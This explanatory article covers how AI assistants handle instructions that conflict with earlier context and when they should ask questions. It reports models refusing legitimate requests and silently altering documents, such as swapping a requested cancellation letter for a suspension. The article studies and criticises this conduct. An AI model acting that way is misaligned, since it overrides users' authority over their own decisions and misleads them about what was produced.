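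Yang began by searching Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for people's accounts of such behavior, and kept 118 reports. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, noted that there had been several "final" attempts, accused the user of procrastinating and refused. Another assistant turned down an unrelated technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly. These reports show that people have such experiences but not how often, because Yang searched for them and people post about what annoys them.

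In the second study, Yang tested six AI models on a controlled version of the conflict. Each model held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Depending on the conversation, the executive defended the decision, wavered but kept returning to it, or came to regret it. The executive then asked, without explaining why, for a document that went against the conversation. Those who had defended the decision or wavered asked for an email offering Alex the job back, while those who had come to regret it asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

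In another test, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran each model 45 times in the first scenario and 15 times in the second.

| Model | Alex: delivered the document | Alex: delivered documents with unrequested changes | Founder: wrote the email as asked | Founder: changed the decision | Founder: withheld the email |
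|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the founder) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests about Alex without it, they delivered all 130 documents. Signs of doubt in the conversation also mattered for some models. Kimi K2.6 delivered 8 of 15 emails after the executive had firmly defended the decision, but 4 of 15 after the executive had wavered.

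Many of the refusals were mild. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude failed to deliver in the Alex scenario, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. A human aide might well ask what had changed before writing such an email, and Yang's executive never gave a reason. But an aide could also have sent the draft along with the question, leaving the decision with the executive.

The models that more often delivered the document sometimes put their disagreement into it. DeepSeek V4-Pro added apologies, self-blame or other conciliatory language to 28 of its 44 documents. In the founder scenario, the founder had decided to drop the company's plans to go public, but more than a third of all responses were emails telling the board that the company was pausing or delaying them.

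After each request about Alex, Yang had the executive ask whether there was anything else they should hear before acting. In 268 of 270 responses, the model gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 delivered every document and then gave an opinion every time. An assistant can therefore carry out an instruction and still tell the user what it thinks they should do when they ask.

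### Why a silent substitution is hard to catch

Yang's third study tested how these interventions affected 360 participants in the United States. Yang wrote all the assistant's replies in advance. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter urging six potential investors to join. In the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000 sixteen days later. All the participants then chose to withdraw their entire investment and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

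Each participant was in one of six groups. In one group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, and 53 people sent it. In another group of 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Of these 60 people, 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter, seven sent a letter that canceled the investment, and eight sent nothing. When Yang later asked the 45 what they finally intended, 34 said suspension and 11 said cancellation, so those 11 had sent a letter that contradicted their stated intention.

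In the other four groups, the assistant questioned the decision, resisted it openly or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. Between 47 and 61 percent of these participants sent a letter, compared with 88 percent of those whose assistant complied. But every letter they sent was the cancellation they had asked for, because repeating the instruction was enough to get it.

An assistant that objects openly tells the user about the disagreement and lets them settle it. If it silently substitutes something else, the user has to discover the disagreement by comparing the result with the request, and has little reason to check. The suspension letter was the kind of document participants had asked for, and they could read it in full. Yet when people who received it rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision, the average was 2.57 on a seven-point scale, almost the same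 as the 2.52 from people whose assistant had complied. The averages for the other four groups ranged from 4.02 to 5.00. Participants could ask for changes, but if they asked only about tone or wording, the revised letter still suspended the investment.

Sugar is even harder to check, because it dissolves. Suppose a user asks for one spoonful in their tea. If the assistant says "You usually take two. Still one today?", the user can answer. If it adds a second spoonful without asking and the user drinks the tea, the assistant may count the empty cup as evidence that two was right. But the user never knew there was anything to correct, so their silence is weak evidence of what they wanted.

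The experiment has some limits. The investment was imaginary, and participants could not edit the letter themselves. Yang asked about their final intentions only after they had acted, so nobody knows how many noticed the change before sending the letter. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, though including them barely changed the result.

Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 people said at the end that they intended to suspend the investment. Only seven people in that group had not sent the cancellation letter, so at least 19 sent it and then said they intended to suspend instead. If the only test is whether the letter matched what people said they wanted at the end, obedience did not clearly do better than substitution.

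However, the substitution may have influenced that final answer. Seventy percent of people in the substitution group ended up favoring suspension, compared with 43 percent when the assistant complied. An assistant that cites a user's later agreement to justify overriding them may have caused that agreement. Even if the assistant were right about what the user would come to prefer, the user could still object that the decision was not the assistant's to make.

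### The right to the tea one ordered

In Milli and colleagues' model, a cup of tea is worth the same to a person whether or not they ordered it, so the order matters only as evidence of what they want. The objection from autonomy is that an order also has authority, because people are entitled to decide how much sugar goes in their own tea. A user who asks for one spoonful and gets two therefore has a legitimate complaint, even if the second spoonful improves the tea.

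Someone who thinks in terms of preferences can reply that people like having their orders followed, and that the assistant should count this as part of what they want. If obedience itself is worth 0.1 to the tea drinker, the assistant would need to be about 92 percent sure that they want two sugars before serving two, up from 83 percent. If obedience is worth 0.2 or more, it should always serve one. On this view, the assistant should do as the user says unless it is very sure that something else would be clearly better.

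Weighing the benefits of departing from an instruction is sensible for most requests for tea, but it treats the user's authority as one more benefit, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. An assistant might calculate that the user would enjoy the afternoon much more with a mild sedative in the tea. Most people would say that the assistant may not add one without asking, however confident it is. People do strongly prefer not to be drugged, but for the rule to prevent this, the assistant's model would have to give enough weight to that preference and to every similar one that nobody thought to mention.

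The case for letting the user decide is stronger when they had no preference before the question came up. Someone offered tea or coffee may picture a large coffee and a small tea on the spot and choose between those. There may be no fact about what this person "really" wanted for an assistant to discover. A defender of inferred preferences could reply that the person's tastes, attitudes to pleasure and views about how they want to make decisions might still settle the question. That is plausible for tea and coffee, but less so for a choice between two careers, where people may be conflicted about which of those things should count.

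A user can also give the assistant permission to depart from later instructions. One of Yang's reports came from a programmer who wanted to learn to design a project and told the assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Similarly, a user might say, "hold me to one sugar, whatever I ask for in the afternoon." An assistant that then refuses a second spoonful is following an instruction, but it still has to judge whether the user meant the rule to apply that day and whether they have since changed their mind.

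OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow instructions partly because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It adds that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This concern applies with more force to a developer than to a friend who overrides one person's request, because a developer that trains a model to override people makes the same choice for everyone who uses it.

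Autonomy does not justify following every order. A child who switches a car to manual driving by accident has not made a decision that anyone needs to respect, and other people on the road are affected by what the car does. The autonomy objection is strongest when a competent adult gives a clear instruction about something that mainly affects them, and an instruction about sugar in their tea is one of the clearest examples.

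### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the premise that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences, which they call the preferentist approach to AI. They argue, in part, that preferences shift and that people construct them from values they can't always rank on a single scale. Learning a reward function from someone's choices may work for a narrow task where the person is willing to trade everything off against everything else, but the researchers think it is unsuitable for an assistant that helps with much of a person's life.

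One proposal is that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on what that ideal requires. Most people already have some idea of how a good human assistant behaves. A good assistant brings the tea as ordered, fixes an obvious mistake, mentions that the mug is larger than usual, and does not secretly improve the drink. They can do this without working out exactly how much the user would enjoy each possible cup.

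The proposal helps explain why substitution seems wrong even when the user is content with the result. Someone who asks an assistant to write a letter trusts it to say what they asked for, and Yang's scripted assistant broke that trust. An estimate of how satisfied each participant would be with the letter doesn't capture that breach unless it includes a separate term for honesty.

A defender of preferences has several replies. Roles have norms largely because the norms serve people, so a norm of obedience could be the policy that best satisfies people's preferences when assistants often misjudge them. Milli and colleagues give much the same advice within the preference framework. An assistant that follows norms also still has to infer what someone wants from evidence about them. "Bring what the user ordered" doesn't settle whether "one sugar" means one spoonful in the large mug. Finally,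 people disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would welcome one that argued with them about sugar, and others would find it unbearable. A shared norm would need to let users choose, so it would still depend on their preferences.

These replies weaken the claim that preferences are the wrong target, but they don't undermine most of the practical proposal. An assistant can use probabilities to understand a request and norms to decide how it may act on its conclusions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review and research agenda that does not try to prove any single thesis decisively.

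### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a set of norms of this kind, though the company writes it. The October 2026 version includes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on its models give directions within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

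According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, a preference that the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The regular who asks for one sugar should therefore get one, however many times they have asked for two before. The rule also applies to developers' instructions. A café's ordering assistant that has been told to add no more than one sugar should not add two just because it remembers that a customer likes sweet tea.

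Under other parts of the Spec, the model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred when it uses memory, and it should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. By that rule, the regular's "one sugar" applies to today's cup but does not replace the preference for two shown by months of orders. KIberblick also reports that the model should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context. A user who wonders why their tea tastes different should be able to find out whether the assistant's memory affected it.

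The Spec lets the model raise questions and concerns about an instruction. According to Mowshowitz, it discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different possibilities where it can. It should check with the person if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, or if it sees an opportunity they may have missed. It can also ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. KIberblick reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when an action is sensitive or expensive, or when the situation is unclear. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

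Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. An appeal to good character generally leaves more to a model's judgment than a fixed ranking of instructions does. Yang's results don't show which approach works better, and Yang did not test how any model's written rules affected its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the most documents, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed the founder's decision in 13 of its 15 runs, which the October rule would forbid.

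Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are arguably one such example, since a wrong payment could be hard to recover and a short question takes little time. Yang's executive would make a harder example, because the instruction was clear, the history suggested the opposite, and Alex's career depended on the email. Yang thinks the assistant should follow a permissible current instruction but may check whether a change is intentional. In the investment experiment, however, letters sent fell from 88 to 61 percent after participants were merely asked whether they wanted to hear the assistant's view. Yang would therefore save such questions for decisions important enough to justify the interruption.

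## When should the assistant ask before acting?

Whether a clarifying question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter.

### The ask-or-act threshold

Suppose a user is about to leave with their tea in a sealed travel cup, so they won't be able to change the sugar later. On some scale of annoyance, getting the wrong amount is a 5 and answering a question is a 1. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, the expected annoyance from acting on it is 5(1 − p). If the user always answers correctly, the annoyance from asking is always 1, because the assistant then gets the tea right. Asking is therefore better when 5(1 − p) is more than 1, or when p is below 0.8.

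When a new user asked for one sugar, the assistant was about 93 percent sure that they wanted one. Serving one has an expected loss of 0.35, so the assistant should make the tea without asking. When the regular user asked for one after months of taking two, the assistant was only 50 percent sure. Either guess has an expected loss of 2.5, so the assistant should ask whether the user really wants one today.

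The assistant should ask before acting when p, the probability that the action is what the user wants, is below 1 − c/L, where L is the harm from a mistake and c is the burden of a question. This threshold is 0.8 only when a mistake is five times as bad as a question.

| Cost of a mistake, if a question costs 1 | Ask when less sure than |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never ask |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent |
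| 20 | 95 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent |

An assistant that is 93 percent sure about the tea should go ahead without asking. If it is equally sure which account a user wants to pay, but a wrong payment would be twenty times as bad for the user as being asked, it should ask. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80 percent sure" would make it ask too often about small things and too rarely about important ones.

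### Leaving the sugar bowl on the table

If the user is drinking the tea at home, the assistant can do better than guess or ask by serving one spoonful of sugar and putting the bowl beside the cup, because sugar is easy to add but impossible to take out. In the earlier comparison of one spoonful and two, a cup with too little sugar lost a fifth of its value, which would be 1 on this scale. Suppose that having to add a spoonful from the bowl reduces the cup's value by only 0.5.

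For the regular, there is about a 50 percent chance that one spoonful is right, which contributes nothing to the expected loss. There is an almost equal chance that they will want to add a second, which contributes 0.25, and a very small chance that they wanted no sugar, which contributes about 0.01. The total is about 0.26, well below the loss of 1 from asking a question. The assistant is as unsure as before, but it no longer has a good reason to ask, and it has still done what the user said.

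The sugar bowl also helps when a new user says only "tea, please". The assistant starts with a 40 percent probability that the user wants no sugar, and 30 percent each for one and two spoonfuls. Serving plain tea with the bowl beside it has an expected loss of 0.45, because a user who wants sugar has to add one or two spoonfuls. Adding one spoonful before serving has an expected loss of 2.15, mostly because some users want none.

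If undoing a mistake would be less trouble for the user than answering a question, the assistant should act even if it is very unsure. Many tasks that seem irreversible have a reversible version. An assistant can save an email as a draft, hold a seat before buying the ticket, or move files to the trash instead of erasing them. Suppose it is 95 percent sure which folder of photos a user wants to delete. If losing the wrong photos counts as a harm of 100, erasing the folder has an expected harm of 5, and the assistant should ask first. If having to restore a folder from the trash counts as a harm of 1, moving it there has an expected harm of only 0.05.

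This works only if the user notices the mistake in time. If there is an even chance that the trash empties before they notice the wrong photos are in it, the expected loss rises to about 2.5, and asking is better again. Yang's investment experiment suggested that people can overlook a change even in a letter they are about to send. An assistant can make mistakes easier to catch by telling the user what it did: "I put in one, and the bowl is here if you want more."

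### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this kind of reasoning to software that offers help without being asked. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

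Each of these actions has one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted).

The expected utilities of acting, asking and doing nothing are all straight lines when plotted against p. The program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of p. Asking is usually better than doing something unwanted, but not as good as doing what the user wanted, so it tends to be best for middling values of p. The program's two thresholds are the points where the line for asking crosses the other two.

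Suppose the assistant is unsure whether the user wants tea this afternoon, and let p be the probability that they do. Making an unwanted cup loses 5 points, not making a wanted one also loses 5, and asking loses 1. To minimize the expected loss, the assistant should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and make the tea if p is above 0.8.

Horvitz also explained why the thresholds should change with the user's situation. A calendar that pops up while someone is concentrating is more annoying than usual, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants it before opening it. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

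If an email mentioned a meeting "next week" without naming a day, the program LookOut opened the calendar at that week and let the user choose a time. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain program prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly, because the user can build on a partial result more easily than undo a wrong one.

The disruption a question causes also depends on its timing. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had found that people spent longer reading them before they wanted to schedule anything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) similarly weighs what an agent would learn by asking during a long task against the disruption of interrupting, and cites research on how long people take to recover from badly timed interruptions. What the agent would gain from asking can also change over time. For example, asking about sugar is useful before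 the second spoonful goes in, but it can't save the cup once the sugar has dissolved.

### What an answer is worth

The simple threshold assumes that the user's answer is always right and settles the matter. A more general measure, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, is the value of information:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V(now).

Here q is a question and y is one of its possible answers. V(now) is the expected utility of the best action the assistant could take without asking, V(y) is the expected utility of the best action after hearing y, and P(y) is the probability of y. The sum covers all possible answers. The assistant should ask if the result is greater than the utility lost by asking. A reliable answer is worth 2.5 for the regular with the travel cup, but only about 0.26 with the bowl on the table.

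Asking is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose users answer wrongly one time in ten. If the assistant is 93 percent sure that a user wants one sugar and the user answers "two", its probability for one falls to about 60 percent. It would still serve one, so it had no reason to ask. For the regular, an answer with the same error rate would cut the expected loss from a mistake by 2, from 2.5 to 0.5, which is more than the loss of 1 from asking.

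*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on distinguishing real changes in preference from tampered memories, analyzes the case where asking the user carries a fixed penalty and the answer may be wrong. Its main result covers an assistant that follows the answer alone, though it adds that an assistant can make fewer mistakes by combining the answer with what it already believed. The analysis provides no evidence about how accurate people's answers are. It also partly defines the right preference as whatever the user confirms, which is a generous assumption for users who have no settled preference.

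Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate these quantities. The model gave a probability to each thing the user might want, imagined the possible answers to a question, and estimated how much better its choice would be after each one. In one test, models played Twenty Questions, identifying an animal for 1 point or a patient's disease for 10. The researchers compared this method with several others, including asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold.

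The best fixed threshold depended on the penalty for asking a question, as the simple formula predicts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 90 percent when the penalty was 0.01 and 50 percent when it was 0.10. The value-of-information method needed no tuning and beat every alternative at the three lowest penalties, by as much as 1.36 points. But it lost to the best alternative at a penalty of 0.10, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average by asking only questions it expects to help more than the penalty hurts, so this assistant probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well for animals but less well for diseases. They also gave every question the same penalty and had the models choose from questions prepared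 in advance.

### Less uncertainty or a better result

Many systems choose the question that would most reduce their uncertainty, without considering whether the answer would change what they do. Suppose an assistant making tea doesn't know whether the user prefers white or brown sugar, but there is only white in the house. Asking would remove its uncertainty but wouldn't change which sugar it uses.

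Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between white and brown sugar. If there is a 5 percent chance that milk would make a guest ill, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, so an assistant trying to reduce uncertainty would ask about the sugar first. But suppose making the guest ill is a loss of 100 and leaving out milk they wanted is a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 5 for serving milk and 4.75 for leaving it out, so asking about milk is clearly worthwhile if the question adds a loss of only 1.

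*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues for rewarding uncertainty reduction, because without that signal models tend to ask safe, generic questions that tell them little. Clarification is also meant to improve how an agent uses its tools, but the paper scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This is practical because nobody has to specify how good or bad each outcome would be. It can also favor learning things about a user that will matter in a later task. However, it may lead an assistant to ask about things that don't affect the result of the current task.

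*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether an agent can find the few missing facts that matter to a decision without asking about the rest. The agent gets a planning problem in which some facts are missing from both the request and the records. A human operator knows these facts but answers only questions about specific objects. Software can compute the best solution to each problem, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each missing fact would change the decision.

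### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced REVOIR, a method that also accounts for later corrections. It uses the assistance game, in which the person's messages are their moves, and applies a penalty for the effort of reading and writing them.

REVOIR first has a language model list several things the user might mean, each in an ordinary sentence. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are its approximate posterior. For the regular, the list might contain "wants one sugar today" and "wants two as usual and misspoke", each with a weight of 0.5.

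To estimate the value of acting, the model drafts a response and scores how well it would serve the user under each interpretation. The weighted average of these scores is the expected reward. If the user can correct the assistant, REVOIR also simulates the correction each possible user would make, updates its weights and drafts a second response. It adds the expected reward from that response, minus the user's effort of correcting it. In the question-answering test, REVOIR estimated the chance of needing a correction as one minus the largest weight.

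To estimate the value of asking, the model writes several possible questions. For each one, it predicts how a user with each interpretation in mind would answer, updates the weights on the interpretations after each predicted answer, and estimates the value of acting on the updated weights. It averages these values and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. If the best question has a higher value than acting immediately, REVOIR asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

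In the tea example, suppose the right cup is worth 5 and a ruined one is worth 0. For the regular with a travel cup, acting is worth 2.5 and asking is worth 4, so the assistant asks. With the sugar bowl on the table, acting is worth about 4.74, so the assistant serves the tea. An assistant that follows an old preference by default never compares the value of acting with the value of asking.

REVOIR values each question as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer, so it can undervalue a question that helps only by making the next one possible. For example, a user might order tea for one of two guests when the assistant knows neither guest's taste. Learning which guest the tea is for may not by itself change how the assistant makes it, but the assistant would then know whom to ask about sugar.

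### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions from CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous queries. One query is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has a different answer for the 1947 film than for its remakes. A language model simulated a user with one meaning in mind, and another model call scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the conversation ended when the assistant answered. In the other, the user could correct it up to five times.

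Each message had no penalty up to a word limit and a growing penalty beyond it. The researchers varied these limits across seven settings using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows averages per conversation for three of those settings.

| Free words per message, assistant and user | Questions when the answer was final | Questions when the user could correct it | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
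|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 and 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400 and 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

REVOIR asked fewer questions at every setting when it could rely on corrections. But at the tightest limit, the user had to step in slightly more often overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on how users feel about corrections. Reading a wrong answer and explaining the mistake may be more trouble than answering a short question beforehand.

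The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that tried to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the answer. At the middle setting, it asked 5.32 questions, and allowing corrections raised the total to 6.91 questions and corrections. It was slightly more accurate than REVOIR, scoring 0.577 compared with 0.562, but it involved the user more than twice as often. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking and 0.619 when the researchers showed it the correct answer. Across all settings, REVOIR closed between about a third and three-fifths of that gap.

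Telling a model to think harder did not have the same effect. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a common method that alternates between reasoning and acting. Above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of checking whether they had understood the question. The study tested small or older models, so stronger ones may be better at judging whether they have understood.

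When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, it did better by answering directly than with any of the methods that involved the user. For example, it listed the actors from several versions of *Miracle on 34th Street*, so the user could pick out the one they wanted. The scoring did not penalize the extra length, which would be more of a nuisance to someone who wanted one name. Still, when a short answer can cover a few interpretations of a question, covering them all can be better than asking.

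The simulated users also rejected some answers that people would have accepted. Nine people from the researchers' university judged whether they would have been satisfied with the assistant's last answer in recorded conversations. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Several of those 10 looked satisfactory but did not match the question's intended meaning. Real users may therefore let some mistakes pass, which would make acting first and waiting for a correction less safe than the experiment suggests.

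REVOIR still performed fairly well when the simulated user was sometimes inattentive. The researchers made the user reply one time in five with something like "just go with your best guess", but REVOIR's own model of the user didn't account for this. When there was no chance of correction, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both models they tried. Neither this test nor the household one involved real users.

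### Making breakfast for sixteen people

The household tasks come from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can discover a user's preferences while preparing breakfast. It has eight tasks, such as "prepare tea and toast", and sixteen fictional users with about 14 preferences each. On average, between five and six of these preferences apply to a given task. One user wants tea black and iced, while another wants it hot with milk, sugar and a little cardamom. A third wants milk served beside the cup instead of mixed in, which is close to the sugar-bowl option.

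The assistant works in a text-based simulated house with six rooms and up to 232 movable objects. It can open cupboards, heat food, mix ingredients and ask the user questions. A language model, given the user's preferences, plays the user. For each preference, a small program checks whether the assistant satisfied it, violated it or never faced it. The score is the number satisfied divided by the number satisfied or violated. If the assistant never makes the tea, it fails every preference about tea.

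Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. They compared the actions of a "teacher" model, which knew the user's preferences, with those of a "student" model, which didn't. When the actions differed, the student proposed a question that might have revealed the missing preference. The researchers kept the question for training if the answer made the student more likely to choose the teacher's action. The training did not penalize extra questions.

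Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same tasks with the same underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B. In the table, "familiar" users are those who appeared in a method's training or examples, if it had any.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompting | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
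| Model trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Ask before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example users | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example users in its instructions, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the model trained to ask, which satisfied about 44 percent. The 56 percent is the fairer figure, because the instructions for familiar users included their actual preferences. Even the model given all the information from the start reached 65.5 percent, because it sometimes left out steps. For example, it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but never put the two together.

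The rule for when to ask does not explain the whole improvement. REVOIR asked about as many questions as ordinary prompting, so its advantage over that method came from asking better questions or making better use of the answers. The way it represented preferences also mattered a great deal. The results in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference, such as "likes tea hot". Another version used the same rule for asking but compared complete profiles of what the user might like. Without example users, that version satisfied only 33 to 36 percent of preferences, no better than ordinary prompting.

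REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went. That probably put it at a disadvantage, since a cook may not think to ask which milk someone wants until they open the fridge. And the simulated users never corrected a dish unprompted, so this test could not show whether REVOIR would have served some things first and adjusted them later.

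### Asking the user or looking it up

The assistant that asked before every action wasted some of its questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an uncertain agent should work out where the missing information is before it asks anyone.

The researchers give the example of a passenger who wants to move to a later flight. One agent asks what "later" means but also asks for a ticket number it could have found in the airline's records. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong one. A good agent asks the passenger about the time and looks up the rest. The researchers also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, by where the missing information was.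 It was in the outside world in 89.1 percent of the steps, and the user had to supply it in the other 10.9 percent. These shares could be quite different for an assistant choosing a gift or planning a holiday, because a shop's database holds many of the facts needed for customer service.

The PROUR method has a language model make several guesses about the user's goal and predict the agent's next action under each one. If different goals lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the predictions are similar across goals but the right action is still uncertain under each goal, the agent looks for facts in the records, the company's policies or other tools. It acts when both kinds of uncertainty are low. The agent deals with doubts about the goal first, because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user wants.

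An assistant making tea might not know whether the user wants milk or whether there is any left. Only the user can answer the first question, but the assistant can answer the second by looking in the fridge. If it already knows the user wants milk, asking them whether there is any left would give them unnecessary work.

On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, PROUR raised the average success rate to 28.2 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the same agent without it and 23.6 percent for the best earlier method. It also took fewer steps than either. PROUR can both ask the user and look things up. A version that could only ask reached 25.2 percent, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9 percent. On the 50 airline tasks, though, the lookup-only version did slightly better than PROUR, at 30.0 percent against 29.3. The scores are low partly because a small model ran the agent. With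 a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.1 to 48.2 percent.

PROUR still bases its decisions on how uncertain the agent is, and it uses the same thresholds however serious a mistake would be. Accounting for the consequences of each option would improve the choice between asking and looking as well as the choice to act. Opening the fridge doesn't inconvenience the user, so the assistant can reasonably do it to settle a small doubt that would not justify a question. If looking something up means reading the user's private messages, a short question may be the less intrusive way to find out.

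## Does the assistant need feedback after every task?

An assistant that never becomes certain about a preference doesn't need to ask "was that right?" after every cup. Once the user has answered a few times, the assistant would learn little from another answer, and asking would still be a nuisance. It can also learn from the cups it doesn't ask about.

### What silence tells the assistant

Suppose a new user has asked for one sugar, and the assistant is about 93 percent sure that one is right. This user says nothing after 98 percent of the cups that suit them and after 70 percent of those that don't. Silence is 1.4 times as likely after a good cup as after a bad one, so each cup without comment multiplies the odds that one sugar is right by 1.4. The odds start at about 14 to 1 and reach about 39 to 1 after three such cups, which raises the assistant's confidence to about 97.5 percent.

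A complaint is much stronger evidence than silence. It is 15 times as probable after a bad cup as after a good one, so it takes about eight cups without a complaint to offset it. If this user complained about the first cup, the assistant's confidence would fall from 93 percent to just under 50, although it would still have to work out whether the sugar was the problem.

Silence is informative here only because the user speaks up more often after a bad cup. If the user were just as likely to stay quiet after a bad cup as after a good one, the assistant would learn nothing from silence, even after a thousand cups. The assistant therefore needs some idea of how often dissatisfied people speak up.

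### How often people say anything

Users of chat assistants rarely press the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback features. The main reasons for not giving feedback were not knowing about the option (35 percent) and lacking the time or interest (27 percent).

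People reveal more in their follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of these messages and found a positive or negative reaction in about 8 percent of turns. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 75 percent of the messages they checked by hand. Among the developers, negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The researchers suggest that people complain because they need a better answer but gain nothing by giving praise. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a similar approach that extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from ordinary chats.

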